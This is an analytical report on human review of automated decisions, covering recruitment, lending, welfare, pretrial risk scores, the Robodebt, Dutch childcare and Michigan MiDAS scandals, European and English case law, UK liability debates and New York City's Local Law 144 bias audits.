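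The candidates recruiters picked from the list scored 0.791, and those they found by searching afterwards scored 0.876. This is encouraging for human review, since recruiters made the AI's choices more equal and their own searches improved equality further. It is unclear how they did this, because they could not see names, photographs or gender. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have aimed for variety, consciously or not.

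The evidence that the combination beats recruiters working alone is weaker. The two averages in the table differ by 0.041, although the paper gives the difference as 0.063. More importantly, recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. On the jobs where they used it, the AI's own top candidates scored 0.710, compared with 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 on the jobs where they didn't use it. Differences between the jobs may therefore explain much of the gap between the two averages.

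Kaya and Bogers compared selected candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. Jobindex doesn't know whom employers eventually hired, but it does know whether candidates responded positively, and jobs with more equal selections had very slightly more positive responses. That gives no sign that fairness made selections worse, but neither the equal selections nor the responses show that recruiters chose the best people.

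### Lenders and benefits staff

Human review can also fail when the employee who has the relevant facts lacks the authority to change the decision. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin internet policy institute HIIG, draws on interviews with German lenders to describe a traffic-light system. Green means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. The front-desk employee who meets the customer generally cannot change a red or green result.

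This saves analysts' time, but the software may return a red result with high confidence for a customer whose income has dropped temporarily because of parental leave. The front-desk employee would know the reason. One adviser told the researchers about parents on leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a colleague suggested processing the application manually. A lender can't rely on informal conversations like this as a safeguard.

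Some lending staff did not know whether their system used AI or fixed rules, or what its limits were. HIIG warns that such staff may accept the system's recommendations uncritically or question them too much. None of the people the researchers described had a complete view of the process, partly because outside credit agencies supplied some of the scores.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that matches claims for a sickness and disability benefit to a profile, and an employee then reviews the case. Computer Weekly's opinion article *Everything, everywhere, all at once* reports that the department recognises in its own risk assessment that employees might simply accept the tool's suggestion. A risk assessment does not measure how often this happens.

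In an American child-welfare system covered by Putri and Syahrina's review, 80 percent of practitioners said an algorithm contradicted their expertise and made them "data brokers" instead of decision-makers. Some caseworkers altered the inputs to increase payments to foster families. Polish caseworkers similarly altered inputs to obtain a different profile. When an agency makes it difficult to disagree openly with an algorithm, caseworkers may therefore alter its inputs instead, leaving the agency with worse data as well as poor oversight.

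### Workload, justification, facts and blame

These workplaces differ in several ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of any one difference. The percentages below also measure different things. The Allegheny figure, for example, covers only calls with a mandatory label.

| Workplace | How often staff departed from the system | What this required | What staff could consult besides the score |
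|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Under 4% of profiles | A reason | The interview |
| Allegheny hotline | 34% of calls labelled mandatory | A supervisor's approval | The call and original records |
| US pretrial trial | 30% of recommendations | A judge's decision | The case and the hearing |
| Jobindex | Skipped the list for 37% of jobs | Nothing | The whole CV database |

Allegheny's staff had to persuade a supervisor, which is more than Poland required, and they still disagreed with a third of the mandatory labels. Having to give a justification is therefore probably not the main reason for Poland's low rate. The supervisor's response may matter more. A supervisor who approves a reasonable departure shares responsibility for it, whereas the Polish caseworkers expected supervisors to hold it against them.

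Workload affects how much use staff can make of the facts available to them. Jobindex tells recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods, which Kaya and Bogers think may explain why the gender balance varied from month to month. Among recruiters who skipped the list, women's relative chance rose from 0.687 for the CVs recruiters saw to 0.813 for the candidates they contacted, who received more attention. This fits the idea that haste makes selection less fair, but Kaya and Bogers did not measure how long recruiters spent on each job.

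Field studies rarely include figures for minutes spent per case, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest measure for Jobindex is a count of recruiters' actions. For an average job, they saw 106 CVs in the search results and opened about 24.

*Access to facts* is the clearest advantage in Allegheny, because workers could check the records that the model had misread. But Angelova's study of judges shows that extra facts can also mislead. An agency should therefore find out which extra facts improve its staff's decisions, rather than just giving them more to read.

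Fear of blame may explain the direction in which people depart from a score. A judge's mistake is visible when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who wants to avoid criticism therefore has a reason to overrule recommendations to release. Allegheny's workers, who were better at correcting scores that were too low, may face similar pressure because a dismissed call can end in a child's death. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, and the Allegheny workers may instead have found it easier to recognise danger than safety.

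### When nobody learns the right answer

Researchers also cannot see what a detained defendant would have done if released, which they call the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a strict judge hears 1,000 cases in which the software recommends release. The judge releases 700 defendants, of whom 140 break the terms of their release, and overrides the software to detain the other 300. The court's records would be the same whether all 300 would have broken the terms, making every override right, or none would have, making every override wrong.

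One solution is to assume that the 300 detained people would have behaved like similar people who went free. Twenty percent of those released failed, so about 60 of the 300 would have failed. Stevenson and Doleac did something like this in Virginia, using people with the same risk score. But if judges detained people because of threats or other warning signs missing from the score, the true number would be higher.

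In a study of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues used a better method, which relies on the fact that some courts assign cases to judges at random. Suppose a more lenient judge hears another 1,000 cases of the same kind.

| | Strict judge | Lenient judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 800 | 100 |
| Broke the terms | 140 | 170 | 30 |

Random assignment should make the two groups of defendants similar. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, plus 100 more, then 30 of those 100 broke the terms. If the only purpose of detention is to prevent such failures, the strict judge was right about roughly 30 of these people and wrong about 70. No one knows whether the other 200, whom both judges would detain, would have broken the terms. So anywhere from 30 to 230 of the strict judge's 300 overrides could have been right. Kleinberg and colleagues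 had to simulate several possibilities for the defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

The range would be narrower if some judges were even more lenient. But the calculation would not be exact if the strict judge sometimes released people whom the lenient one would detain. Even with a perfect estimate, someone would still have to decide whether a 30 percent risk justifies detention.

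Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a second difficulty, *omitted payoffs*, where the decision-maker may have aims the researcher has not measured. A judge who passes a long sentence on a low-risk offender may be punishing a serious crime, not predicting another. A call worker in Allegheny may decline to investigate a high-risk family because the county investigated it last week. Counting these decisions as errors would mistake a different aim for a bad prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced this problem by studying bail decisions in which the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

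Comparing results before and after a launch can mix the system's effect with the effects of other changes made at the same time. AUTO-WELF (2025), a research project on automation in welfare, points out that new systems often arrive with changes in staff's tasks and responsibilities. In Allegheny, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in policy or in the types of calls when the software arrived, which makes their comparison more convincing. A randomised trial avoids the problem by comparing people who have the score with people who don't over the same period. It can show whether providing the score improves decisions on average, but it can't identify which individual overrides were right.

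The benefits agency can check its decisions more easily than a court can. An investigator could establish whether a claimant had too much in savings last month, even after the payments stopped. But when a court detains a defendant because of a prediction about what they would do if released, nobody can observe whether the prediction was right. A second judge who reviews the file can say only whether they would have made the same prediction.

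## Public inquiries and court cases

Some of the best-documented failures of automated decisions involve government benefits, partly because investigators can often determine afterwards who was overpaid. Governments in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan wrongly demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Inquiries, audits and lawsuits later established much about who could have stopped the demands.

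### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. If someone didn't explain a discrepancy, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights, treated the result as the person's real income and calculated a debt.

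Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, lost the job, and then claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$500 in each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (an invented rate), the software would calculate an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in total. The scheme could add a 10 percent penalty, raising the alleged debt to A$2,860, even though the student owes nothing.

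Before Robodebt, the department had compared its records with tax data for years, and compliance officers investigated the discrepancies. Each year they took about 20,000 of the most suspicious files, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact payments. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the official inquiry's overview, explains that Robodebt moved most of this work to a website because the expected savings depended on it. The scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments. People had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. The designers deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters.

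In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would average the income of most of the others. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who summarised the inquiry's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This is only partly right, because staff who follow an unlawful rule still produce unlawful debts. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version of the scheme, which still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if the person didn't respond. The old compliance officers were a real check because they could get the actual figures from employers.

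Several people outside the compliance division recognised the problem.

| When | Who raised it | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy | The proposal went to Cabinet without mentioning averaging |
| During the scheme | Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, who cancelled individual debts | The department corrected those cases and continued averaging |
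| August 2018 | Outside solicitors, in a draft opinion | Nobody finalised the opinion or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers handling a court case | The department chose to recalculate that claimant's debt to nil, which could end the case without a ruling |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General | The government stopped relying on averaging alone two months later |

The tribunal was best placed to help claimants and often did, but each ruling corrected only one debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other claimants could not easily learn that they had a winning argument.

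The Commonwealth Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme and began doing so in January 2017. Senior officials told the Ombudsman's office that the department had dealt with the 2014 legal concerns by giving people a chance to correct the data. This was untrue, because that opportunity had always been part of the plan. Announcing the results in *Ombudsman publishes report on Centrelink's automated debt system* (Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017), the acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, criticised the system's usability, planning and testing. But his report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), also concluded that the business rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was legal. The investigation had made the scheme harder to challenge, partly because the Ombudsman's office relied on explanations from the department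 it was examining.

In November 2019 the Federal Court declared, with the government's agreement, that averaged income alone could not establish a debt. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. It had expected the wider package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Money could not repair all the harm; by early 2017 newspapers had reported the suicide of a young man who had received one of the debt notices.

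The inquiry referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson, of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. It did not refer anyone for prosecution because key admissions in its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal trial and it considered the remaining evidence insufficient.

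The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It recommended that agencies publish business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions. It also recommended publishing significant tribunal rulings, giving frontline staff better ways to report problems, and legally requiring public servants to assist the Ombudsman. These measures would help people who discover an error get officials to act on it. According to Services Australia, which succeeded the department that ran the scheme, the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle. The remaining, unnumbered recommendation was to repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents.

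### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to estimate which applications for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors or fraud, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these reviewers received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they could read the file but could not check the reasons for the score against it. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether an applicant was Dutch as an indicator of risk, which was unlawful and discriminatory.

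The model was only one cause of the affair. A separate fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped the benefits of parents who used them, often with little evidence about the parents themselves. The tax authority also applied an all-or-nothing rule, so a family could lose its whole benefit over a small gap in the paperwork. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but couldn't prove a €200 contribution to the childminder might have to repay all €10,000. Parents whom officials judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence could not get an ordinary repayment plan. Even a careful reviewer would have ruined some families financially by applying these rules correctly.

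The Netherlands' highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, although the courts were supposed to catch such problems. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote in 2017 that the authority had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow her advice. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families the same year. Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament had to do further work to reveal how widespread the problem was.

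A parliamentary committee published its findings in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") in December 2020. It blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament for passing a harsh law, and judges for upholding its harsh application. The cabinet resigned in January 2021. Prosecutors decided that month not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, but the data protection authority later fined it. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000.

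Parliament eventually worked well as a forum, in Bovens's terms, because it questioned ministers in public and the cabinet fell. But the families had needed a forum years earlier, when a judge could still have cancelled the demands.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The software checked claims against employers' records for discrepancies. Like Robodebt, it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a period and treat them as undeclared income in weeks when the person had earned nothing. It sent questions to claimants, often through online accounts they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, it could find them guilty of fraud without an employee looking at the case.

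The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving US$1,000 could owe US$5,000 before interest. The state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed the fraud findings it had made from October 2013 to August 2015. The results are unusually useful because they separate cases the software decided alone from those that involved a person.

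| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases | Wrong | Approximate number wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

The difference may show that human involvement prevented some false accusations. But the agency did not assign cases at random, and staff may have handled cases where fraud was easier to establish. Either way, an error rate of 44 percent is very high for accusations of fraud. The figures don't show how long employees spent on each case or whether they could contact the claimant.

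Claimants and their lawyers saw the errors first, because they knew what the claimants had earned and reported. A union and several claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and the agency stopped making fraud findings without human review that August. Michigan's auditor general also criticised the system in 2016. The agency refunded about US$21 million and reassigned its director. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state then agreed to settle for US$20 million.

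### Testing the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system can instead protect the technology and the organisation behind it, by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only whether the system had signalled it to close, not whether it had closed. The operators misread the situation, and many later accounts emphasised their mistakes more than the panel's design. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly warns that arrangements for human involvement often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and says the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat.

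The three benefits cases do not fit Elish's concept well. Robodebt and MiDAS had removed many of the employees who could have been blamed. The Dutch reviewers were still in place, but the parliamentary committee looked mainly at ministers, senior officials, legislators and judges. In all three cases, the authorities first blamed claimants, treating them as people who had misreported their income or committed fraud and often expecting them to prove otherwise. Stretching the concept to include claimants would lose what is distinctive about it, because they did not have even nominal control over the system.

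It fits other cases better, such as the false facial recognition match that Detroit's police chief blamed on investigators' work. In Britain's Post Office scandal, people who ran local branches were prosecuted for shortfalls caused by Horizon, their faulty accounting software. They used the software every day but could not see the faults inside it.

The three benefits failures can't show that moral crumple zones are rare, because all three became famous enough to attract investigators who could question senior people or obtain internal documents. If an organisation blames a junior employee and everybody accepts the explanation, there may never be an inquiry.

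These cases suggest that requiring human sign-off, the obvious remedy, carries a risk. If an agency responds to Robodebt by having one caseworker sign 10,000 recommendations, the error rate may stay the same while the caseworker becomes the person to blame.

### Loomis and the judge's discretion

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on oversight by the person using a risk score. Green criticises this reasoning as circular. Eric Loomis, charged over a drive-by shooting, denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The COMPAS software rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned this when imposing a six-year prison sentence. Loomis argued that it was unfair to use a score whose workings the vendor kept secret.

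The court rejected the appeal but limited how judges could use such scores. A score could not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long, and judges had to explain what else supported the sentence. Reports containing a score also had to carry written warnings that the vendor had not disclosed how the software weighted its factors, that scores were based on groups of offenders, and that some studies had raised concerns about the treatment of minorities.

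The warnings in *Loomis* may do some good. *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* (Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci, 2024) reports emerging evidence from simulated trials that telling judges about a tool's relatively low accuracy can counteract some automation bias. But the *Loomis* warnings don't include an accuracy figure. A judge who reads them knows to be careful but doesn't learn how often similar scores are wrong or whether this defendant's score is likely to be too high.

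### European courts look at what the human did

European courts have been more willing to examine whether humans had a real role in decisions. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had been involved in the decisions, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was much more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated. Uber had not shown, for example, that anyone had discussed the accusations with the drivers in person. The ruling helps claimants because the company, which held the relevant records, lost on this point when it could not prove its account.

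The Court of Justice of the European Union decided *SCHUFA Holding* in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay loans. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and that person asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA gave general information but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only produced scores and that the bank made the decision.

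The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

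This makes it harder for an organisation to escape the rules by putting a person at the end of the process. It could also affect the benefits agency's vendor, but only if the vendor calculates the scores itself and sends them to the agency. A vendor that only sells software is harder to call the decision-maker, because the agency runs the software and produces the scores.

The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. An override rate would be relevant evidence, since *SCHUFA* concerns a score's influence, not its accuracy. But caseworkers who agree with 99 percent of recommendations might have reached the same conclusions independently. The agency could test this by having them decide some files without seeing the recommendation. If they stopped 5 percent of those claims, but 20 percent of a similar group when the software recommended stopping 20 percent, the software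 would clearly be strongly influencing their decisions.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn their personal data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

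A company might satisfy this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises, because whoever writes it still chooses which changes to mention. However, the court also limited the use of trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal one must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which can see what the company left out and must weigh the interests on both sides.

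The right to this explanation covers the automated decisions described in Article 22, so a claimant might again have to show first that the caseworker's involvement was not meaningful.

### A duty to ask whether the system works

English courts can also examine what a public body found out about a system before relying on it. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), an officer checked each facial recognition match before anyone acted on it. The Court of Appeal still ruled against the police, partly because they had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. Neither the officer's check nor the vendor's wish to keep its training data confidential removed the obligation to take those steps.

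That part of *Bridges* depended on a statutory duty to consider equality. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) argues that the ordinary common-law duty to inquire can go further. If AI materially influences an official decision, the public body should investigate whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. Huq thinks how much it investigates should depend on the statute and on how heavily the body relies on the system. Unlike the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions, this duty would apply even when a person was meaningfully involved.

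The duty comes from the 1976 *Tameside* case. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, but the education secretary ordered it to continue with an earlier plan to replace them. The secretary thought there was too little time to select pupils, particularly as teachers had threatened not to cooperate, but had not established whether the council could select pupils without their help. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it.

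The benefits agency would have to decide whether the claimant is entitled to the money. A score of 87 does not help with that decision unless somebody knows how often claims with that score turn out to be invalid. The agency would also need to know whether the vendor had tested the software on people like the claimant, such as seasonal workers.

A caseworker with ten minutes per file can't carry out this investigation. But the duty belongs to the public body, so it could investigate once, repeat the work when the software changes, and tell caseworkers what it learned. This is a good reason to prefer Huq's approach to one that depends on each reviewer being alert.

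The main limit is that courts mostly let public bodies decide how much to investigate. In the 2014 *Plantagenet Alliance* case, the High Court explained that a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed. It is not enough that further inquiries would have been sensible or desirable. The missing information must be so important that the decision was irrational without it.

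If the benefits agency bought the software after reading a brochure and never asked for an error rate, Huq's argument would give the claimant a plausible case. If the agency had tested the software on 200 old claims, it would probably be safe from that challenge, even though a test on 2,000 would have been much more informative. A court could accept the agency's inquiry as adequate without deciding whether the software was accurate enough.

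The administrative lawyer Paul Craig argues that the duty should be more demanding where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and questions whether the existing test is strict enough. Huq replies that the test can adapt, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about its reliability more important to a rational decision. Huq's reading of the cases is reasonable, but it is an argument about what courts should do, and it depends on judges recognising which missing facts about a model are essential.

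Zerilli and colleagues identify another possible legal challenge, which is that an official who relies uncritically on software may be unlawfully *fettering* their discretion, meaning that they follow a fixed rule without considering the individual case. If an outside company built the software, the official may also have improperly delegated the decision. Both claims concern how the official reached the decision, which can be hard to prove. A claim under *Tameside* could be easier to support with documents, because it concerns whether the agency has test results.

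### Redress and liability in the UK

A claimant can use these arguments only if they know that software was involved and can afford to challenge the decision. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that existing law leaves some people harmed by AI without redress. After receiving more than 70 written submissions and holding ten evidence sessions, the committee found that people often do not know that AI affected them, that opaque systems make results hard to explain, and that no single body coordinates regulation.

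The committee also found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the deployers who use their systems, although deployers often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. The committee's summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that UK law applies mainly once a system is in use. Regulators lack the power to test systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks.

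The committee wants a dedicated AI law and a single regulator. High-risk systems would need approval before use, and everyone in the supply chain would have to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks. Those steps would depend on their role and the seriousness of the harm. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the report's 59 numbered findings. The committee said that just having a human in the loop is not enough to make human involvement meaningful.

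Moving some responsibility to developers makes sense for faults that deployers cannot see. A small employer that rents recruitment software has little chance of testing how the developer trained it. But the proposal would not have prevented Robodebt, because the government department devised the unlawful method itself. In the benefits example, the vendor should answer for a faulty model, but the agency should still be responsible for giving its caseworker ten seconds per file.

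Two months earlier, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. According to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the taskforce considers English private law largely capable of dealing with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Victims could rely on established areas such as contract, negligence and product liability. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* reports that the taskforce expects contracts to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence applying where there is no contract.

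The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the taskforce considered whether private law contains suitable remedies, while the committee also considered whether people could find out about the harm and use those remedies. Much of the committee's concern is about contracts, because a powerful developer can write one that leaves the deployer liable. The benefits claimant has no contract with the vendor, so they would probably have to sue in negligence and show that the vendor owed them a duty of care, breached it and caused their loss, perhaps without access to the model.

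The government had two months to respond to the committee. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

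## Audits and compliance checks by outside examiners

Courts mostly examine an automated decision after it has hurt someone, but New York City's Local Law 144 requires an outside check earlier. Employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates, as the *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (NYC DCWP) explains. The department began enforcing the law in July 2023.

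New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* sets a penalty of up to US$500 for a first violation and US$500 to US$1,500 for each later one. Each day an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so the employer could owe about US$547,000 for a full year.

### What the bias audit measures

The auditor works out a selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This is the share of the group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor then compares the groups:

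impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under the "four-fifths" rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but does not set a minimum.

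When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but the median may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median. The women's ratio is 0.92, which looks fine. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 14 of them are men, the ratio is 0.06 ÷ 0.14, or 0.43.

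The audit also does not cover the recruiter's decision. In the first example, a recruiter might interview 25 of the 50 men and 10 of the 40 women whom the tool advanced. Women's chance of an interview would then be 0.4 times men's, but the published ratio would still be 0.8. A recruiter could also make the result more equal, as recruiters at Jobindex did, and the audit would not measure that either. Gerchick and colleagues note that hiring often involves people and several connected tools, so testing one tool alone gives an incomplete picture.

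### How employers decide that they are not covered

New York City's AI hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

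Suppose two employers rent the same software. The first gives its score a weight of 40 percent, and the interview and work experience 30 percent each. This employer needs an audit because the score carries more weight than any other criterion. The second also gives the score 40 percent, but gives the interview 45 percent and experience 15 percent. This employer doesn't need an audit as long as the score never overrules the other criteria, even though the score has the same weight in its decisions.

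Each employer applies this test to itself, and an applicant cannot see the weights. As with Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation can avoid its duties by saying that a person plays a large enough part in the decision. In New York, an employer that says this also avoids the audit that might have led someone to question the claim.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested how much a job applicant could find out from employers' websites. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

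The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, some may have decided that theirs is not covered, and others may have sent notices to candidates by email. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the law required one, a situation the study calls "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent employers of warehouse or restaurant staff.

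### What the published audits contain

Thirteen of the 18 reports were distinct, and they contained 386 impact ratios, only nine of which were below 0.8. The tools in these reports may treat groups fairly equally, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it.

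Employers have a reason to withhold low ratios. A low ratio does not breach Local Law 144, but publishing it could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The city's penalty may look small in comparison, especially if the city is unlikely to impose it. *Null Compliance* also mentions an employer that removed a report with low ratios for two groups, though the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

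Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, which was the share of individual ratios that were low, not the share of audits with a low ratio. The 13 earlier reports had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3 percent chance of being low, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio.

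Data quality is a bigger problem. Three-quarters of the reports used records from real hiring, but the rules let auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Another 16 percent used test data. In one case, the test data were fake scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats anyone.

In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *s* members of a group advanced out of *n* who applied, and *x* applicants did not state their group, the group's true selection rate lies between

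s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x).

The lower limit applies if all the unknown applicants belong to the group and none advanced, and the upper limit applies if they all belong to it and all advanced. If 50 people in the first example had not stated their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 40 ÷ 150 to 90 ÷ 150, or 0.27 to 0.6. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives an impact ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, so reviewers can conclude very little from the published 0.8.

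In the audits that gave enough information for this calculation, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the other applicants.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

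Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and where employers had posted the results. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits. The department had taken the 32 names from researchers' lists of companies with published audits. Both reviews therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and neither can show how many others should have posted an audit.

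The department relied mainly on complaints, but applicants would have had trouble making one. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to test it, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

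*Null Compliance* said the department relied on complaints because the law did not allow it to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller, however, found that the department could do so but rarely did. The Comptroller's view seems more convincing, since the department had chosen to review the 32 companies. The department also had a workbook for investigations and access to the city's technology office, but used neither in that review.

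The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to study why it received so few complaints.

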